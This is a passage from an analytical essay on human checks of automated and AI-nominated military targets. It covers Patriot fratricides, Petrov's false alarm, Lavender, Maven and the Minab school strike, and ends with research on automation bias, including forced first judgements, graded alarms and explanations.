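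### A veto that lasts about a minute

When Patriot is in automatic mode, its operators have only a veto and few opportunities to influence a decision, although they can still abort an interceptor in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that its designers adapted this mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many more things can be mistaken for a missile.

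On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot compared each track's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF) signals, with criteria stored in its computer. As the Tornado began its descent, it met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The inquiry found these criteria much too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than just those Iraq was known to have.

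The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They launched after an IFF check on the track got no reply, but the missing reply was already one of the reasons for the machine's identification, so the check wasn't independent of it. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, and that the aircraft's crew didn't know. That fault contributed to both the software's error and the battery crew's.

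A wider view of the airspace might have exposed the mistake. However, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the system would likely have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms.

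The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile. Hawley implies that Patriot units were using automatic mode at the time, in which case the system would have launched it and the crew would have failed to stop it. The difference may not have mattered much for a crew trained to trust the system, because someone who approves whenever they are unsure makes the same errors as someone who can't decide in time to use a veto.

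After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference then produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile, detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

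Under the standby procedure, the system needed the officer's approval to fire, instead of firing unless he vetoed it, and he gave that approval unintentionally. An army board thought he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor and recommended reprimanding him for not doing so. Hawley calls the board's judgement hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

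Patriot performed well overall in the war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending and destroyed at least eight. Friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights over the same 30 days, and Patriot mistakenly fired at two of them. That is about one in every 20,000 flights, a far lower false-alarm rate than any baggage detector's. But two of the 11 targets Patriot fired at were false, because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

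Suppose the crew had time to correctly settle only half of those 11 cases. If Patriot fired unless the crew vetoed it, it would still fire at all nine missiles and at one of the two false targets. If Patriot needed approval to fire and the crew withheld it when unsure, it would hit no friendly aircraft but would leave four or five missiles unopposed. Which arrangement is better depends on what those missiles would have hit and on whether crews do withhold approval when unsure.

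The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's "largely automatic" operation suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to match. It also found that the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.

Hawley agrees that crews trusted Patriot too much, but he is less confident that giving them more control would solve the problem. He thinks people are very poor at watching a system that is nearly always right and stepping in at the right moment. A general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argues that if a crew isn't properly trained, the system is in practice fully automatic, whichever mode it is in.

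He had warned the army about these problems in 1992. But after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot seemed to do well, the army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Since 2003, it has taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that it had not made training much longer. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when crews met situations they had not practised.

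He doesn't want to abolish the automatic mode, because a large missile attack could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot. Crews can also trust the system too little and slow it down when it needs to act quickly.

### Petrov's five missiles

In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre recounts that Oko, a Soviet satellite system for detecting American missile launches, reported one just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Soviet forces were already on alert because they feared retaliation for shooting down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

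Petrov, the duty officer, had to judge the warning and report to his superiors. The system reported one missile and then four more. Within a few minutes, he told his superiors that the warning was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

He gave his reasons in interviews years later. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, because launching only five would invite retaliation without preventing it. He also knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which worked independently of the satellites, showed no missiles.

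The empty radar screen was weak evidence of a false alarm. The radar couldn't detect missiles beyond the horizon, so real ones would not have appeared until some minutes after the satellites detected their launch, and Petrov had to report before then. The small number of missiles was stronger evidence, because interpreting it depended on his knowledge of nuclear strategy rather than on the satellites' measurements. But an attacker might have begun with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders, and Petrov later said he had been far from certain.

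In the agreement table, this was a right override that produced a correct rejection. But Petrov did not control any weapons. His superiors could have rejected the warning themselves, or the radar could have contradicted it a few minutes later, so we can't know that a different report from him would have led to war. He also gave his explanation from memory, long after he knew he had been right.

### Two friendly jets over the Red Sea

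A more recent case partly resembles both the Vincennes and the Patriot incidents. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's investigation, reports that the crew of the first jet ejected just before a missile destroyed it, and that a second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet.

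The jets appeared on Gettysburg's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles. The strike group's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment and the data link between its ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over on Gettysburg and didn't know that the ship's IFF was malfunctioning. Observers on the ship also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

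The crew were under pressure. Houthi forces in Yemen had just answered American strikes with drones and missiles, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that they did so earlier than the crew had expected. But lack of time explains this shootdown less well than the Tornado's, because someone could have told the new shift about the IFF before any jet approached, and the Navy had had weeks to deal with the faults.

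The jets' crews could see the mistake but had trouble stopping it. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. An order would probably have come too late for the two jets, since the ship fired both missiles within about a minute, but it could have helped the third.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly enough to stop a colleague's mistake. The officer on Vincennes who said "possible COMAIR" did speak up, but the only response was a raised hand.

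### How much a missing reply tells us

The crews of the Patriot battery and Gettysburg both took a missing IFF reply as a sign of an enemy. The strength of that evidence depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. An enemy missile never replies, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the share of friendly aircraft that stay silent. If 1% stay silent, a missing reply multiplies the odds of an enemy by 100. If faulty equipment raises that share to half, a missing reply only doubles the odds, and a crew that still assumes 1% would overrate the evidence fifty-fold.

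Even the stronger figure, a ratio of 100, raises the odds of an enemy to only 1 in 40 when there are 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, as in Iraq. The track's speed and direction would have to provide the rest of the evidence.

The same applies to the radio warnings that the Iranian airliner did not answer. The Department of Defense inquiry found that its pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the emergency frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Many pilots with no hostile intent would also have failed to answer.

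| Case | What the machine showed | What the crew did | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Five missiles | Rejected the warning | The attack was oddly small; radar showed nothing, but it was too early to tell |
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft of unknown type | Treated it as a descending fighter | No fighter's radar signals; another ship saw no threat |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | Accepted the classification | Almost none, because of poor communications |
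| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | Made launchers ready, which fired one | The army's board thought there was enough to abort |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unknown aircraft | Treated them as missiles | Several signs that they were friendly |

A rule to trust the machine might have saved the Iranian airliner, but it would have led Petrov to report a nuclear attack. If crews had followed a rule to distrust it, they would have spared the Tornado, but they could also have let through some of the nine ballistic missiles. These cases don't show how often either rule would succeed, because people investigate disasters and celebrate narrow escapes but don't write a report each time a crew correctly leaves an airliner alone. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence operators, adds two more disasters, the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020.

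It seems more promising to ask what the crew know that the machine doesn't. Petrov knew something useful, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado knew almost nothing beyond what was on their screens. But outside knowledge can also mislead. The crew of Vincennes knew that Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and they had been warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. American ships in the area had challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before, but only two of the challenges were to airliners. That experience would lead a crew to expect a military aircraft, although well over a thousand commercial flights crossed the region every week.

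The response to one kind of error can also make the opposite error more likely. In 1987, Iraq mistakenly attacked an American warship, USS Stark. The Navy then told its commanders they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing, and the inquiry lists the attack on Stark among the reasons Vincennes fired a year later. After Patriot destroyed the F/A-18 in 2003, the US Air Force barred batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask permission, as Hawley points out, but there were no more of them to shoot down in that war.

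## How much can a person check before approving an AI-nominated target?

A Patriot crew has about a minute to decide whether to fire at an incoming missile. An army planning strikes on buildings can usually choose how long its officers spend checking each target, because most of the buildings will still be there the next day. That choice matters more now that software can propose hundreds of targets a day.

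The value of a check also depends on the information officers compare each proposal with. On 28 February 2026, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, that US intelligence files still listed as part of a naval base. Rereading those files would not have revealed the mistake to an officer.

### From data to a nomination

Militaries call this kind of software a decision-support system, because it nominates targets and people approve them. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer by Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, follows one nomination through a fictional war involving types of AI that real militaries have.

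The system first combines phone records, satellite images, drone video and social media posts, a step known as data fusion. Image-recognition software detects trucks at a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a text message, which the system translates as "launching soon". Telecoms records link the phone to a man called Christo. Other software scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army, and Christo scores 7, the lowest score that counts as membership. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the rating. Commanders quickly approve the target and send a drone.

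In this alarm review, the threshold is 7, so the analyst never sees people who score 6. The analyst also can't read the local dialect and has to trust the translation when checking the text message.

Much of the evidence also depends on Christo having been the person using the phone. If he had lent it to a cousin, the text message and the six calls to enemy soldiers would both be misleading. An analyst who treated them as two separate reasons for suspicion would make the double-counting mistake that Kong and colleagues describe.

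### Finding a vehicle and finding a lawful target

During the 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, software from the Pentagon's Project Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, draws on Katrina Manson's book about the project and on the American broadcaster NPR's interviews with Barakat, one of the passengers. Barakat said that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The strike killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that civilians had been harmed.

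The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was deciding that it was a threat.

Under the laws of war, attackers must do what they feasibly can to verify that a target is a military one. They must also call off the attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. A correctly labelled picture of a truck can't settle either question, because both depend on who is inside, what they are doing and who else is nearby.

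Air Force Times reports that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting platform, uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. This saves time, but a draft can apply the law correctly and still be wrong about the target. If the file describes a school as a naval building, sound legal reasoning will lead to the conclusion that the building is a lawful target.

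### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The best-known allegations of rushed approval concern Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. They said that Lavender scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents on how likely they were to be militants, and at one point marked about 37,000 people as suspects. An internal check of several hundred cases had found it right about 90% of the time. The officers said that after this check, reviewers often spent around 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

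The 10% error rate is the share of Lavender's alarms that were wrong, so its positive predictive value was about 90%, far higher than any airport detector's. But if the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had little or no connection to an armed group. Across the population of Gaza, that is a false-alarm rate of under 0.2%.

Checking the target's sex could catch some of Lavender's errors, such as a militant's old phone that now belonged to a woman. It couldn't catch a male civil-defence worker or a man who shared a militant's name, which the officers mentioned as typical mistakes. Nearly every real militant would also pass the check, so a reviewer's "yes" added very little to Lavender's nomination.

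The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definitions. Part of the disagreement may be over what to call the software, since a database that combines sources can also produce a ranking. But the officers and the military gave incompatible accounts of how carefully people checked targets. The officers were anonymous, and the military released no approval records that would show which account is right.

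If the officers were right, the 20-second check was mostly a decision about how much labour the army was willing to put into checking. Checking all 37,000 suspects for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or a little over a month of ordinary working days for one person. Checking each for half an hour would take 18,500 hours, which fifty people working ten hours a day could finish in 37 days. That is a lot of labour but possible for an army, and much of the work could be done before anyone planned a strike.

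Abraham's sources also described strikes on family homes that the target had already left, because nobody had checked again just before the attack. Spending more time checking the target's identity would not have prevented these strikes.

Later reporting gives more weight to the limits commanders set on civilian harm. In December 2024, a *New York Times* investigation found that an Israeli order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians, for a much wider range of targets than before. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law. Under such an order, a reviewer could correctly identify a junior militant, follow the rules and still approve a strike that endangered 20 civilians. Better software or slower review would have changed who was on the target list without lowering that limit.

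The Lemkin Institute, a genocide-prevention group, argues that a twenty-second assessment can't amount to meaningful control of targeting, because meaningful control requires considering foreseeable changes in the situation. This seems right for a decision to bomb a home. Twenty seconds might be enough to reject an obvious mistake, but it is hardly enough to open the evidence behind the AI's score.

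### What Maven does

Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the Maven Smart System under a $1.3 billion contract. According to Air Force Times, the system combines satellite imagery, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen, then classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans.

Some of the speed comes from removing clerical work. According to KTVZ, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to work across eight or nine systems and were "literally moving detections left and right". Removing this work does not reduce accuracy, and it could give people more time to look at the targets.

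Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven in exercises with a targeting team of about 20 people, who matched the output of a team of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour. Twenty people sharing that work equally would have 72 seconds for each decision. The comparison doesn't measure how many targets either team got wrong.

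Accuracy figures for Maven are older and worse. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Image recognition has probably improved since then. If people are still better at it, there is a good case for having them check, because Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs did best when the person was the stronger member. They would need to examine the image as well as the label.

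A high confidence score from the system can't replace checking the target. In 2021, an Air Force general said that an experimental targeting system had been right about 25% of the time in realistic conditions, while its confidence score was 90%. A reviewer who read that score as a probability would have approved about three wrong identifications for every right one.

### A thousand targets in a day

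The war with Iran was Maven's largest known test. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials credited Maven with identifying top-priority targets and helping to choose weapons. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The monthly figure averages about 430 a day.

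The average time available for each target is easy to calculate:

$$t = \frac{60 \times R \times h}{N \times k}$$

Here *t* is the number of minutes one reviewer can spend on one target. *R* is the number of reviewers, and *h* is the number of hours each works in a day. *N* is the number of nominations a day, and *k* is the number of people who must check each nomination. The table assumes 12-hour shifts with no breaks. The reviewer numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

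| Reviewers | 1,000 targets a day | 430 targets a day | 1,000 a day, two people checking each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 minutes | 17 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 33 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 167 minutes | 36 minutes |

These review times are upper limits, because they are based only on targets that people approved. If reviewers rejected half the nominations, they would have to examine 2,000 to approve 1,000, which would halve the time for each. Under a daily quota of strikes, careful reviewers who reject more nominations therefore have less time to check each one.

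Officers didn't need to do all the checking on the day of the strikes. Military planners keep files on fixed sites, such as naval bases and missile factories, for years, so a thousand strikes on the first day could rest on thousands of hours of earlier work. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies military technology, told O'Connor that militaries mostly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. For fixed sites, that may mean relying heavily on files that somebody checked long ago, so the reviewer also needs to know what has changed since.

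### What happened at Minab

A Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on the first morning of the war. UN and Iranian officials say at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, reports at least 175 deaths and says a preliminary Pentagon inquiry blamed an American "targeting error". Just Security, a legal affairs site, describes three strikes on the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved children into a prayer room, which the second strike hit.

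The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall between the two by 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency's file still listed the building as military. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly created the coordinates from that file without checking it against current images or intelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a *Washington Post* report with much the same explanation of a probable intelligence error on the target list.

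An analyst spotted changes at the site years before the strike, according to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report. Investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the intelligence systems weren't connected. The New York Times (2026) reports that the agency had historically given Iran's navy less attention than its missiles, which may help explain why nobody had corrected the file.

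There may also have been a late chance to stop the strike. CNN reported in July that senior officers had received messages that intelligence on targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*, published in Pearls and Irritations, reports that commanders ignored them. If so, this was closer to Kenwood than to a failure to notice, because people raised a correct objection and the strike went ahead anyway. But nobody could have identified which file concealed a school from a warning that many files were old.

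AI's role in the error is less clear than that of the old file. Investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused it. According to the New York Times, Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts may be true if "suggesting" meant ranking sites already in the files, but neither shows whether the software proposed this building, moved it up the list or had nothing to do with it. Former military officials told Semafor that "humans — not AI — are to blame", because people had maintained the outdated data.

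In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had selected the school struck in Iran and whether a person had verified it. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers were still demanding the findings in mid-July. By then, investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

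The old file and the failure to check it are enough to explain the strike without any AI error. Officers made similar mistakes long before they had such software. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after targeters misidentified the building and their databases did not have the embassy's new address. Maven may still have contributed at Minab by getting the school onto an approved list faster than anyone could re-examine it.

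### Checking a record against itself

What could a reviewer at Central Command have found in the time available? Most of the quick checks would have confirmed the mistake.

| Check | Where the evidence comes from | Would it have revealed the school? |
|---|---|---|
| Do the coordinates match the file? | The same file | No |
| Does the legal justification follow from the file? | The same file | No |
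| When did someone last review the site? | The file's history | No, but it could have shown that the file was old |
| What does a recent satellite image show? | New evidence | Probably, since the wall was visible |
| What does a web search show at this address? | New evidence | Probably, since the school had its own website |
| Has any analyst left a note? | A separate system | Yes, if the reviewer could find it |

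The first two checks can catch a typing error or a bad argument, but not an outdated file. The file would match itself equally well whether the building was a barracks or a school, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no evidence of which it is, however many reviewers confirm the match.

Imagine 1,000 nominations, ten of which are for buildings that have become civilian since the last review. Reviewers who spend 14 minutes rereading each file will find none of the ten. If they instead spend two minutes checking a recent image of each building, and the images reveal eight of the ten, they will keep eight civilian buildings from being approved as targets. This would take about 33 hours of work, which three people could do in a 12-hour shift. The 80% is a guess, and some changes of use would be invisible from above, but in this example the source of the evidence matters more than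 the time spent reviewing it.

Reviewers can also sort nominations by the date each file was last reviewed and refuse to approve the oldest without a new image. This would focus their limited time on the files most likely to be out of date. If half a percent of military buildings turn civilian each year, a file last reviewed a year ago has a 0.5% chance of wrongly listing a building as military, and a file last reviewed ten years ago has a chance of nearly 5%.

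This is also an argument for more software. A program could compare every nominated building with recent imagery, maps and school websites, and find a note in a database that an overworked officer would never open. The Decoder notes that AI is supposed to close the gaps the investigators found. Such a system might have saved the school if someone had built it to look for reasons not to strike as well as reasons to strike.

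Most of the people best placed to insist on that had gone. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% in February 2026, and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. The military therefore had fewer people studying what it hit by mistake while it had a much faster way of nominating targets, though this doesn't prove that a larger staff would have caught the error.

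### Somalia before and after Maven

Supporters hope that AI will make strikes more precise and so spare civilians. In November 2026, Airwars published Shabibi's study of an early test, the US campaign against the militant group al-Shabaab in Somalia. Maven's image recognition reached the US base at Baledogle in December 2017. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased after the introduction of AI, and that there is no evidence the technology reduced it.

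The evidence doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used its algorithms remains classified, so the analysis has to rely on when the software arrived instead of comparing strikes that used it with strikes that didn't. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, and American forces then struck more often. More strikes under looser rules would probably have harmed more civilians even without image recognition.

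Deaths are also hard to count in places few journalists can reach, and the US military usually confirms fewer civilian deaths than outside groups record. The results concern early software. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars, so it is a poor guide to a campaign with closer supervision.

Still, the study weakens the claim that better detection automatically protects civilians. If Maven helped crews find more vehicles and people, and commanders struck more of them, civilian harm could rise even if each identification was more accurate. The Pentagon could allow a proper test of the claim by disclosing which strikes used the software, how many nominations people rejected and what later investigations found.

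### The military's case and the critics'

Commanders have good reasons to want these systems. Retired general Joseph Votel, who used to lead Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can process huge amounts of data much faster than people can. If an army takes a week to find a missile launcher, the launcher may already have moved. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) quotes Hegseth, who presents AI as a race in which the United States "absolutely" has to stay ahead.

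David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, says people should remain in charge, with AI supporting the process of finding and striking targets but not controlling it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans make the final decisions to strike, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Ukrainian drone makers told Air Force Times that they also leave the final decision to an operator. One of the makers, Ihor Matviyuk, said automatic targeting works well against targets in the open but captures less than half of the targets on his front because of camouflage.

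On 16 September 2026, a congressional human rights body examined whether that final decision is enough. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026) lists Feldstein among the five witnesses, who came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research organisations and a university ethics centre. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not guarantee control over decisions made with AI.

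Deptula and the critics are partly talking about different things. He is concerned with who has the authority to strike, and nobody disputes that American officers had it in Iran. The critics doubt that an officer with a long queue of targets and a prepared recommendation will use that authority to refuse. Cadets in the aircraft experiment could at least look at the plane before deciding whether to believe the adviser. An officer who sees only a label, a score and a legal summary has formal control but very little information for deciding whether to approve the target.

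Rejection rates would help settle the argument. If officers rejected a fifth of Maven's nominations, and most of those were bad, the military's account would look convincing. If they rejected one in a thousand, we would need to know whether the software was very accurate or the officers were approving nominations without checking them.

Feldstein also objected to the strategy, telling O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces and shipping. A person can verify every target on a list correctly without considering whether destroying them will win the war.

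### What the rules require

The main American rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last reissued in 2023, requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't set a minimum review time, a number of reviewers or a source of evidence they must consult. That flexibility makes sense because the rule covers both missile defence and planned bombing, but it also makes the rule very hard to violate.

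Sources disagree on whether the directive still requires human judgement. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote in March that a January Pentagon memo on AI had apparently dropped the requirement. In June, the advocacy group ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) still described the directive as calling for human judgement and urged Congress to put the principle into law. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), a Senate defence bill would do this for the directive's 2023 version. The same article quotes a critic who points out that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress.

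The directive covers weapons, whereas Maven nominates targets for people to strike with ordinary missiles. The House version of the bill would extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst called this a "big change."

International talks on autonomous weapons have a similar gap, because an agreement might not cover software that only recommends targets. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed a UN draft in September 2026 that combines prohibitions with regulations and emphasises the human role in using force. The clearest international wording on automation bias that covers military AI in general is in a political declaration the United States launched in 2023. It asks states to train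 personnel to "mitigate the risk of automation bias", but it isn't legally binding, and states can promise training more easily than time to check targets.

The leaders of the United States and China discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained such an agreement. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Even a written promise of human involvement would allow a person to approve a target in 20 seconds.

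The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a House bill from July 2026, comes closer to what a reviewer needs. It would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That would guard against a model that invents or misreads something, but it might not have saved the school in Minab, because the outdated file was a source that wasn't AI. The second source also has to be recent and different from the one the software used to generate the target.

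## Which changes to the arrangement reduce errors, and how are they tested?

A recent, separate source of evidence can expose mistakes that rereading a file never would, but organisations can't always provide one. They can also change when reviewers make their judgement, how the machine reports its answer, what training reviewers get and which cases reach them. These changes have had mixed results.

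### Judging before the machine answers

A person who must record an answer before seeing the machine's can't copy it. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing measure because it interrupts the habit of accepting advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises earlier trials in which such measures reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three such measures failed in a trial where 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants who didn't much enjoy effortful thinking.

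People who judge first may still change their answer when the machine disagrees. In the drone experiment, students judged first but gave way in 58% of the cases where the robot contradicted them, even though its answers were random. An organisation therefore gains more by using the first answer, for example by sending every disagreement to another judge, than by letting the person quietly withdraw it.

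The added time depends on what people already look at. In the earlier example of a million bags, a reviewer who spends seven seconds on each of the detector's 90,000 alarms needs about 175 hours. Judging every bag first would take over 1,900 hours. Airport screeners usually look at every bag already, so for them the added time is small.

A forced pause is an easier alternative. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants whose trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before they could decide. The pause reduced over-reliance and made final decisions more accurate. Ten seconds is negligible when planning an air strike, but it would more than double the time a screener spends on a typical bag. An airport would also have trouble knowing when to impose the pause, since screeners' trust ratings in the Swiss experiment hardly predicted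 how they responded to alarms.

### Grading the alarm

An alarm without grades looks the same whether the machine is nearly certain or barely over its threshold. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey say that people commonly respond to frequent false alarms by ignoring alarms, which is dangerous, or by checking all of them, which wastes time. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, sorts cases by how probable a threat is. Zhou used four grades in the subway test: danger, warning, possibly safe and safe.

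Suppose the detector in the million-bag example could label 5,000 of its 90,000 alarms "danger", and those included 50 of the 75 bombs it had flagged. One in 100 "danger" alarms would be real, compared with one in 3,400 of the rest. In the same 175 hours, a reviewer could spend a minute on each "danger" alarm and about four seconds on each of the others. The 25 bombs among the other alarms would get less attention than without the labels.

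Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, found that people made fewer wrong decisions with an alarm that had three grades of likelihood than with a binary alarm, and fewer still with four grades. But in Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey's *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, participants could look up information to check an alarm, and when the researchers made checking more costly, graded alarms had no advantage over binary ones.

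The format of an aid's confidence grades seems to make little difference to how well people use them. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) tested a 93% accurate aid that showed its confidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a rating, a phrase or a phrase with a picture. People used the aid about equally badly in all five formats. Grades may help people decide where to spend their time without helping them combine the machine's evidence with their own.

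Grades also have to be accurate. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that misaligned signals about how much to trust cyber-security alerts led to worse decisions than the ordinary display, and attributes this to overconfidence and misused thresholds. The Air Force system with 90% confidence and 25% accuracy would have produced very misleading grades.

### When explanations help

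An explanation is useful if it makes the machine's answer easier to check. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. If the machine draws a frame around a gun on an X-ray image, the screener can easily check the answer by looking at the object. If it instead describes "dense material consistent with explosives", the screener still has to work out what the material is.

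Explanations can also make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, probably because a plausible reason feels like additional evidence even when the software derived it from the same data as the answer. The draft legal justifications for air strikes carry this risk. Even a simple frame can do harm when it marks the wrong object, as the miscues did in the airport experiment.

*First Impressions* (2026) cites a more encouraging experiment on predicting diabetes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. The benefit may have come from the reflection rather than the explanations. An organisation considering explanations can test them by measuring how often people accept the machine's right answers, and separately its wrong ones, with and without explanations. If explanations raised both rates, it would mean that people trust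 the machine more, but not necessarily that they understand it better.

### Telling people to stay sceptical

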